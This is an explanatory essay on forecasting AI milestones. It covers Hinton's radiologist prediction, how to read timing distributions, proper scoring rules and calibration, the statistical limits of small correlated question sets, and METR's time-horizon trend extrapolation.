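# Forecasting when AI developments will happen, and whether foresight gives control over them

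## What is being forecast, and what control over it would mean

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will gain particular abilities and what will follow. Some forecasters extend measured trends. Others model what drives progress, such as computing power and research labour, or collect judgements from experts, crowds and, lately, AI systems. Much of this work first appeared on blogs and forecasting websites rather than in academic journals, but policymakers and investors now consult it.

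Most readers of a forecast hope to act on it. The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the classic statement of that hope in 1830, in the *Cours de philosophie positive*: from science comes foresight, and from foresight comes action. He held that people who know the laws of a phenomenon can predict it, and that prediction lets them act on it to their advantage. Applied to AI, the maxim becomes the claim that foreseeing a development gives people the power to prevent, hasten, delay or shape it, which can be tested against evidence. It is doubtful that foresight alone gives them this power, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change when it happens.

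The claim that foresight gives control matters in practice in December 2026 because the forecast dates are close. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The heads of several leading AI companies have proposed ways to slow it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that if dates this near are right, much of the preparation governments might make will have to happen very fast or will come too late. If the dates are wrong, people who rearrange their plans around them will be worse off.

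### Milestones, and what vague wording does to a forecast

A milestone is a stated AI achievement with criteria that let anyone judge whether and when it happened. For example, someone might forecast that by the end of 2030 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will clear a system to interpret adult chest CT scans with no physician looking at the image. This forecast has an actor, an act, a deadline and a public record to check. Nobody can grade a forecast that "AI will transform medicine by 2030", because it has no criteria for what counts as transforming medicine.

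Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most popular target in the field, needs specific criteria before it can serve as a milestone, and people choose very different ones. Sarma and colleagues collect the main definitions. One requires AGI to do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third compares systems with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition and gives a percentage score (27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor, GPT-5). The related term "transformative AI" is defined by AI's effect on the economy rather than its abilities, and requires change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

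The choice of what to forecast can change the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the later target as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which may account for part of the 69-year gap. But a gap that large also suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either would happen.

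A forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where members of the public enter probabilities, needs questions precise enough to be settled eventually. Its question-writers therefore pick narrower targets, which are easier to reach, so the platform's dates are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. Readers therefore need to know the criteria to interpret a forecast date.

### Capability, deployment and effect: the case of the radiologists

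In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though "It might be 10 years", according to a radiology resident's 2024 article in The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers extraordinary confidence and no pushback from the two other eminent AI researchers on the stage.

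Readers disagree about what Hinton meant deep learning would be better at. In *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the remark to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could replace radiologists completely, regulation aside. Another objected that radiologists also perform image-guided surgery. Hinton has also described his prediction in different ways. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. A year later he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans.

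Those readings refer to different stages of a technology, which Sarma and colleagues separate into capability (what a system can do), deployment (how widely people use it) and effect (what changes in society as a result). An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Hinton's "do better" is about capability, "wouldn't be reading scans" is about deployment, and the advice to stop training people makes sense only as a forecast of effect.

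Hinton's forecast was fairly accurate about capability. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Later products beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. But most models looked for a single finding in a single type of image, and accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* presented results for a broader system, covering 50 conditions and more than 237,000 CT and X-ray exams. The AI-drafted reports had rates of clinically significant error similar to or lower than those in the radiologists' original reports. That is close to what Hinton described, and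 it came at the end of the ten years he gave.

Deployment has lagged. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 radiology authorizations up to December 2025, but an authorization permits a company to sell a device and doesn't measure whether anyone uses it. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Mosaic's models, which draft reports for a radiologist to edit and sign, are still awaiting authorization.

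Contrary to the forecast, hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent over ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Hinton gave two reasons for the error in a June 2026 interview for the Big Technology podcast, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). The first is that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading them gets faster and cheaper. The second is that he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

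The first reason is stronger, and there was already evidence for it in 2016. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital measured productivity gains of 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

How much the second reason explains depends on how radiologists spend their time, and estimates differ. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which direct image interpretation took 36 percent of their time. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two observational studies to get about 67 percent, which also includes performing procedures. If the higher figure is right, Hinton's student was less unusual, and growing demand must be most of the explanation. Langlotz's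 projection is consistent with that. It finds that AI could cut the hours radiologists work by 33 percent in five years (with a range of 14 to 49), but that job losses are unlikely because the volume of imaging keeps growing. Langlotz estimated many of the inputs from experience because nobody has measured them.

Neither reason concerns the rules on payment and insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and calls his forecast "way early". In 2023 he gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists.

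### How to read a timing forecast

A full timing forecast spreads probability over all the dates on which a milestone might arrive, and reserves some for the possibility that it never does. "Five years, or it might be 10" gives two dates but no probabilities. A full forecast is usually drawn as a cumulative curve, whose height at each date $t$ is $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, the probability that the arrival date $T$ falls on or before $t$. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100 percent if the forecaster thinks the milestone might never come.

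Take an invented forecast, made at the start of 2025:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 12% | 16% |
| 2027 | 18% | 34% |
| 2028 | 14% | 48% |
| 2029 | 10% | 58% |
| 2030 | 8% | 66% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 82% |
| 2036–2050 | 9% | 91% |
| After 2050 | 4% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | |

The modal date is the most likely one, where the curve climbs most steeply, which in this example is 2027. The median date is where the curve crosses 50 percent, during 2029. A forecaster who gives "never" more than half the probability has no median date. The tail is the probability that remains after a given date, such as the 34 percent that lies beyond 2030 here. AI forecasts often have a long right-hand tail, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed by decades, and this makes the median later than the mode.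 Someone who calls 2027 the most likely year may therefore think there is about a two in three chance that 2027 will end without the milestone.

The median also moves later as time passes without the milestone arriving. Suppose it has not arrived by the end of 2027. The forecaster removes the 34 percentage points assigned to dates up to then, rescales the remaining 66 to total 100, and finds the new median in early 2031. That is about two years later than before, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone has not yet arrived.

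Many readers of the best-known forecast in the field have confused its mode with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story, period by period, of a fictional company that builds superhuman AI. Its authors chose a concrete story because claims about the future are often too vague to check, and accepted that it could depict only one of many possible futures. The title refers to their modal year, but many readers took it as the date by which the authors expected such AI. Their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's, for AGI, at 2031. Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 when the draft was nearly final, and a rewrite would have taken a lot of time.

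In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario to explain this. Soon afterwards several newspapers reported that the group had pushed its dates back, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that some of them still compared the old mode with a new median. The dates had moved later, but that comparison exaggerates the change. Applied to the table above, it would show a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

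### What there is to control

Control here means the ability to change a development by one's own action. There are several kinds, and a person or institution can have one without the others. They may be able to change whether the development happens, when it happens, who does it, or what form it takes. They may also be able to change how prepared other people are for it without changing the technology itself.

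In radiology, probably no one could have controlled whether a model like CheXNet came to exist, since it is free and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Timing was easier to influence, at least for deployment. Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening for computer-aided reading of mammograms in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet at seven clinics that researchers followed, the software led to 20 percent more biopsies and no additional cancers found. Public money very likely sped up deployment without producing the intended benefit. Medicare withdrew the extra payment in 2018.

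Other rules determine who reads the scan and what form the technology takes. Medicare and Medicaid pay only for a physician's final reading, which keeps a human in charge. The FDA holds software that works alone to a much higher standard than software that assists. IDx-DR, an eye-disease screener and one of the few autonomous products to meet that standard, has to reject poor photographs and refer the patient to a human. Setting these rules didn't require knowing when machines would outperform radiologists.

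Hinton's forecast could have done most harm to preparedness. Gans separates the prediction, which lay within Hinton's expertise, from the prescription to stop training people, which depended on much outside it. The prescription also required looking about a decade ahead, because a US radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college. A student who gave up the idea in 2016 would otherwise have been finishing about now, in the middle of a shortage. The resident in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, conclude that planners should be humble about which jobs AI will erase and work on who gets trained, which people can control. Both run training programmes, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the shortage is real. By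 their figures, the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, than a labour market of its size would normally have.

Hinton foresaw a capability but had no part in writing the rules that governed its use. The officials who wrote them had a good deal of control and didn't need his forecast. For foresight to give control, as Comte's maxim says it does, a forecast has to help someone see which action would change the outcome. A probability alone seldom does this. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether any particular action would change that probability.

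## How skill in timing forecasts is measured

An official who receives a 20 percent forecast needs to know whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable. One outcome cannot prove the forecast wrong, whether or not the event happens, because events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. People can instead check a long run of forecasts, using a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Meteorologists developed many of these rules because they learn every day whether it rained. AI forecasters use the same rules but have far fewer outcomes to apply them to.

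### Three scoring rules

The oldest scoring rule still in common use comes from Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters were "playing the system". They often found it easier to analyse the scoring scheme than the weather, and then forecast whatever would score best.

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

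$$(p-y)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 80 percent scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its numbers are twice as large.)

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. It differs from the Brier score most in how it treats confident mistakes. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according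 to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

Neither rule takes account of how far off a date was. If a milestone arrives in 2026, someone who expected it in 2027 was nearly right and someone who expected it in 2040 was not. The ranked probability score captures the difference by turning one question about a date into several yes/no questions. Has the milestone arrived by the end of 2026? By the end of 2027? By the end of 2028? The score is the sum of the Brier scores on all of them. With a cut-off at every instant instead of every year, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(t)$ is the forecaster's cumulative curve and the milestone arrives at $t^*$, then

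$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t \ge t^*\}\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{t \ge t^*\}$ is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. The result is in years. For a forecaster who names a single date with certainty, it is simply the number of years by which they missed.

Suppose three forecasters give the following probabilities and the milestone arrives in 2026.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Later | Log score (higher is better) | Ranked score (lower is better) |
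|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | −2.30 | 1.46 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | −0.92 | 0.46 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | −2.30 | 0.91 |

A's log score is $\ln 0.1$ and B's is $\ln 0.4$. For the ranked score, A's cumulative probabilities at the three cut-offs are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The event had happened by all three cut-offs, so A's squared gaps from 100 percent sum to $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.4^2 = 1.46$. B's sum to $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. Some guides, including one by weather scientists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, divide the sum by the number of cut-offs to keep the score between 0 and 1. On that scale A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.15.

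A and C have the same log score because both gave 2026 only 10 percent. C's ranked score is much better because C put 70 percent on arrival by the end of 2027. C would do worse than A on an ordinary Brier score summed over the four columns (1.22 against 1.10), because that score treats 2027 as no closer to 2026 than "later" is.

B did best here, but that is weak evidence that B is the better forecaster. Even if A's probabilities had been exactly right, there would have been a 30 percent chance of arrival in 2026 or 2027, and B beats A in either year.

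The "later" column also keeps the CRPS finite when a forecast gives some probability to "never". The CRPS works only for forecasts with a finite average date, and a forecast that reserves 5 percent for "never" has none. If the milestone arrives, the forecaster's curve stays 5 percentage points below 100 percent at every later cut-off, and the penalties add up without limit. The scorer therefore has to choose a last cut-off and group all later dates with "never".

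### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other statement has a worse expected score. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but announces $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

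The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70 percent, 0.25 from reporting 90 percent and 0.30 from reporting 100 percent. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is $q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its slope to zero again gives $p=q$. The ranked score is a sum of Brier scores, one for each cut-off, so a forecaster does best by reporting the whole curve honestly.

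Some rules that look just as reasonable fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the unsquared gap $|p-y|$ as an example. Its expected value is $q+p(1-2q)$, which is linear in $p$, so the best announcement is always 0 or 1. The forecaster who believes 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 70 percent and 0.30 for announcing 100 percent.

The equivalent mistake with dates is to reward forecasters with the probability they gave to the year that turned out to be right. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this linear score is improper and encourages people to exaggerate the probability of their most likely value. The invented forecast in the previous section gave its most likely year, 2027, a probability of 18 percent. Its author would expect a reward of about 0.12 for reporting the full table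 and 0.18 for putting everything on 2027, even though they think the milestone probably won't happen that year. Public reputation probably works in much the same way, because people remember who named the right year, and this gives forecasters a reason to name a single year boldly.

### Calibration, resolution and skill

An average score combines several qualities, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates cases where an event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration and no resolution.

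The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two. Suppose a forecaster answers $N$ yes/no questions and uses the probability $p_k$ on $n_k$ of them. Let $\bar o_k$ be the fraction of those $n_k$ events that happened, and $\bar o$ the fraction of all $N$. Then the average Brier score is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

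The last term measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only the overall frequency.

For example, a forecaster might give 80 percent to 50 events and 20 percent to another 50. If 35 of the first group and 15 of the second happen, the actual frequencies are 70 and 30 percent, so the forecaster is overconfident. Miscalibration is 0.01, resolution 0.04 and uncertainty 0.25, which gives an average score of 0.22. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets miscalibration as the improvement the forecaster would get by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it. In this example, forecasting 70 and 30 percent would improve the score to 0.21.

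Skill is accuracy beyond that of a simple baseline on the same questions. The usual measure is $1-S/S_{\text{ref}}$, where $S$ is the forecaster's average score and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for one who is worse. The forecaster in the example has a skill of only 12 percent against a baseline of 50 percent for every question. Skill was higher in an example from Brier's 1950 paper, where ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. The baseline was a forecaster who knew in advance that it would rain on three of the ten occasions and said 30 percent each time. That forecaster would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts had a skill of 55 percent.

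A forecast's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline when the thing being forecast has a trend. Siegert tests computer forecasts of European summer temperatures, whose average CRPS was 0.138 degrees. Their skill was about 36 percent when measured against the long-run average of past summers. But European summers had been getting warmer, and the previous summer's temperature was a more accurate baseline than the long-run average. Against that baseline, the skill fell to about 23 percent. AI has a much steeper trend. A forecaster compared with a baseline of "no change" will look skilled merely for knowing that AI is improving, so a fair baseline has to extend the trend.

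Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, though the advantage from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows. The verification working group also warns that skill scores are unstable on small samples, and samples of AI questions are usually small.

Murphy's formula is also hard to apply to AI questions because it assumes that all the questions concern the same kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, examine a tournament funded by US intelligence whose questions ranged from elections to infectious disease. Across such varied questions, the overall frequency of "yes" depends on how the organisers worded each one. "Will any model score above 85 percent on this test?" and "Will every model stay at or below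 85 percent?" require the same knowledge, and a forecaster gets the same Brier score on either. But swapping one for the other can change the calibration and resolution that the formula gives. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the results over many possible choices of which outcome to label "yes".

### Carlini's survey of 90 percent ranges

Checking calibration usually takes years, but one survey showed, before any answers were known, that its respondents were overconfident. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI. Readers answered half of them with a probability and the other half with a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer.

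Carlini (2025) published the spread of the readers' ranges less than three months later in *AI forecasting retrospective*. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer from 0 to 100 lay inside more than half of them. Whatever the result, at least half of the readers would be wrong, though each had claimed to be 90 percent sure.

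At least half of the readers would miss on this question whatever happened, so one surprising event can't account for the result. Normally, a single question is weak evidence about calibration, because one surprise can make many sensible forecasters miss together. Carlini found the same overconfidence across the questions. He suspects that people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work are overconfident, as are those who think language models will never do anything useful.

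The readers could have guaranteed a hit on the contest question by answering "0 to 100". Counting hits is therefore a poor way to score ranges, because it favours ranges too wide to be informative. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score, which adds a penalty to the width of the range if the answer falls outside it. For a 90 percent range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed. If the right answer is 95, a range of 70 to 85 scores $15 + 20 \times 10 = 215$, a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, and a range of 60 to 98 scores 38, the lowest and therefore best score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts only one miss among the 90 percent ranges that AI experts gave in 2016, but the hits are impressive only if the ranges were narrow.

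### Scoring milestones that are still pending

The most important AI milestones have not arrived, so nobody can yet calculate the full ranked score for forecasts of them. We can calculate part of the sum, because every cut-off date that has passed has a known answer. The invented forecast in the previous section gave its milestone a 4 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and 16 percent by the end of 2026. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, the score so far is $0.04^2+0.16^2$, or about 0.03. The logarithmic equivalent is the natural logarithm of the 84 percent probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet", or about −0.17.

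A partial score of this kind favours whoever expected the milestone latest. Someone who saw no chance of it before 2040 has a perfect record at the end of 2026 and will keep it until the milestone arrives. If it arrives at the start of 2029, that person takes the maximum penalty at the end of every year from 2029 to 2039. A sceptic's good record on a pending milestone therefore shows only that the sceptic has been right so far.

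Leaving out pending milestones causes the opposite bias. Suppose each of ten milestones has a true 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and three do arrive. A calibrated forecaster gave each milestone 30 percent, and an enthusiast gave each 90 percent. If a reviewer scores only the three that arrived, the enthusiast does better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.49. Over all ten, the calibrated forecaster does better, with 0.21 against 0.57. Reviewers can avoid this bias by setting the scoring date in advance and scoring every milestone on the list, whether or not it has arrived.

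Forecasting tournaments measure skill in timing forecasts by giving every question a deadline. In the tournament that Merkle and Hartman studied, competitors updated their forecasts daily until the event happened or the deadline passed. The organisers averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then across questions, so that questions that stayed open longer did not count for more.

A forecast with a deadline is marked wrong even if the event happens soon afterwards. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, the record of an annual review run by investors, includes a 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The reviewers graded it a miss after a year, but it later came true. They defend the strict grading by saying that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is reasonable for a yes/no claim, but it gives the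 same mark to a forecast that was a year early and one that was twenty years early. A ranked score, applied to a forecast that gave a probability curve over time, would have distinguished them.

Some forecasters also publish predictions about intermediate steps, which can be checked sooner. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* evaluates early predictions from the *AI 2027* scenario, whose main milestones are still pending. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent.

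That was a clear miss, but it is hard to know how much it counts against the main forecast. That depends on how closely the test tracks progress towards automated AI research, which the forecasters were also guessing.

### Records selected in hindsight

People usually choose which forecasters to examine after the results are in, and they look up those who became famous for a success or, like Hinton on radiologists, for a failure. Luck alone produces some remarkable records. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A reader who then learns of that person's record has no way to see the other 999 records.

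A survey that records everyone's answers in advance removes much of this problem. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, one such survey for 2025 asked eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one on revenue and one on public attention to AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Luck is a less likely explanation for three colleagues in the top tenth than for one. But the three work together and share many views, so their results are not independent evidence. The list also includes only staff who had agreed to attach their names to their forecasts.

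To be compared fairly, forecasters must also have answered the same questions at about the same time. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. Of the 413 entrants, 275 made their forecasts after OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger model, and so knew more than the rest. The organisers also ranked the two groups separately. Carlini's questionnaire has a similar problem because readers could answer as few questions as they liked. Someone who skipped the hard ones may get a better average than someone who tried them all.

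Hindsight can affect AI forecasters more directly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations that asked language models about events that happened before their training data ended, so the models could recall the outcomes. In other evaluations, the models' web searches returned documents written after the outcome. The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, which means waiting for the results.

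### Few questions, and one common cause

Even a fair list of questions must be long to show that one forecaster is better than another, because the difference between good forecasters is often small. Lee and colleagues report that on one benchmark in 2024, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average Brier score of 0.122 and a group of superforecasters had 0.096.

Suppose that the true difference between two forecasters is 0.02, and that on individual questions the difference in their scores varies around this average with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $n$ independent questions, the uncertainty in the average difference (its standard error) is $0.2/\sqrt n$. By the usual statistical standard, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times the standard error to count as real. Setting the two equal gives

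$$1.96\times\frac{0.2}{\sqrt n}=0.02,\qquad n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 384.$$

With 384 questions, the chance of detecting the difference is still only 50 percent, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80 percent chance requires about 785 questions. With eleven questions, the number in the 2025 survey, the standard error would be 0.06, three times the difference. Lee and colleagues likewise criticize some studies of AI forecasters for drawing strong conclusions from samples that were too small.

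Those figures hold only if the questions are independent, and AI questions are not, because many of them depend on the general pace of progress. If one forecaster expects faster progress than another, they will disagree in the same direction on nearly every question. Whichever of them is right about that year's pace will win most of the questions, so even a large set of questions mostly tests that one disagreement.

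If each pair of questions has correlation $\rho$, meaning here the correlation between the two forecasters' score differences, then $n$ questions carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 400 questions and a correlation of 0.1, this is $400/40.9$, or about ten. Adding more questions hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is also ten. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 400 questions to about 80. To get the information of 384 independent questions at all, the correlation would have to be below about 0.0026.

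The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true value will depend on the questions and on how the two forecasters differ. The 2025 survey did have a common theme. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as a way to track something like the *AI 2027* view of the world, in which automated AI research speeds up everything else.

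The results were not perfectly correlated, however. AI Futures Project's staff did well on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where progress was faster than the average forecaster expected. They did badly on tests of software engineering and AI research, where they had expected more progress than there was. Eleven questions from a single year are too few to estimate the correlation.

With a correlation of 0.1, a record of 400 questions could still be enough to identify a bad forecaster. On the assumptions above, it would give an even chance of detecting a score difference of about 0.13, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and someone who answers 50 percent to every question. It would not be enough to tell which of two good forecasters to trust about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Adding more questions about the same year would barely help. Because the pace of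 progress varies from year to year, the record would need questions spread over many years, and a forecaster can add only one year of results each year.

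## Forecasting by extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast when AI will reach a milestone is to find a number that has been changing at a steady rate, assume the rate will continue, and calculate when the number will reach the required level. This doesn't require a theory of why AI improves, but it does require a measure that stays useful for many years. Most AI tests don't stay useful that long, because models soon get nearly full marks and scores on the harder tests that follow can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this left forecasters without a long trend to extend. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offered a measure that could cover both weak and strong models.

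### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster.

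To measure the tasks' lengths, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and estimated the length.

Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

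$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Fitting the curve gives values for $h$ and $\beta$. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50 percent, so $h$ is the time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

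The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from April 2025. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Progress has since been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results from November 2026, which include new and harder tasks. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

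### From a trend to a date

If the horizon is $H_0$ at date $t_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a threshold $H^*$ at

$$t^*=t_0+D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right).$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A working month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. The table shows how long it would take from 20 November 2026 to reach a working month and a working year of 2,000 hours.

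| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.63 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (June 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.21 | 22.4 months (October 2028) | 43.5 months (July 2030) |

Switching from the faster trend to the slower one nearly doubles the wait. Raising the threshold from a month to a year multiplies it by 2.4, so the choice of threshold matters at least as much as the slope, although people argue much more about the slope.

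Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. No length corresponds to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose to have without human researchers over the best human researchers without AI. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Forecasters who use horizons to predict when such a milestone will arrive, as the AI Futures Project does in its model, have to pick a finite length to represent it.

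They also have to decide how reliable the system must be. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50 percent, though it was growing at about the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the delay between reaching 50 and 80 percent success at two doublings, which took 14 months at the old rate and would take about seven at the new one.

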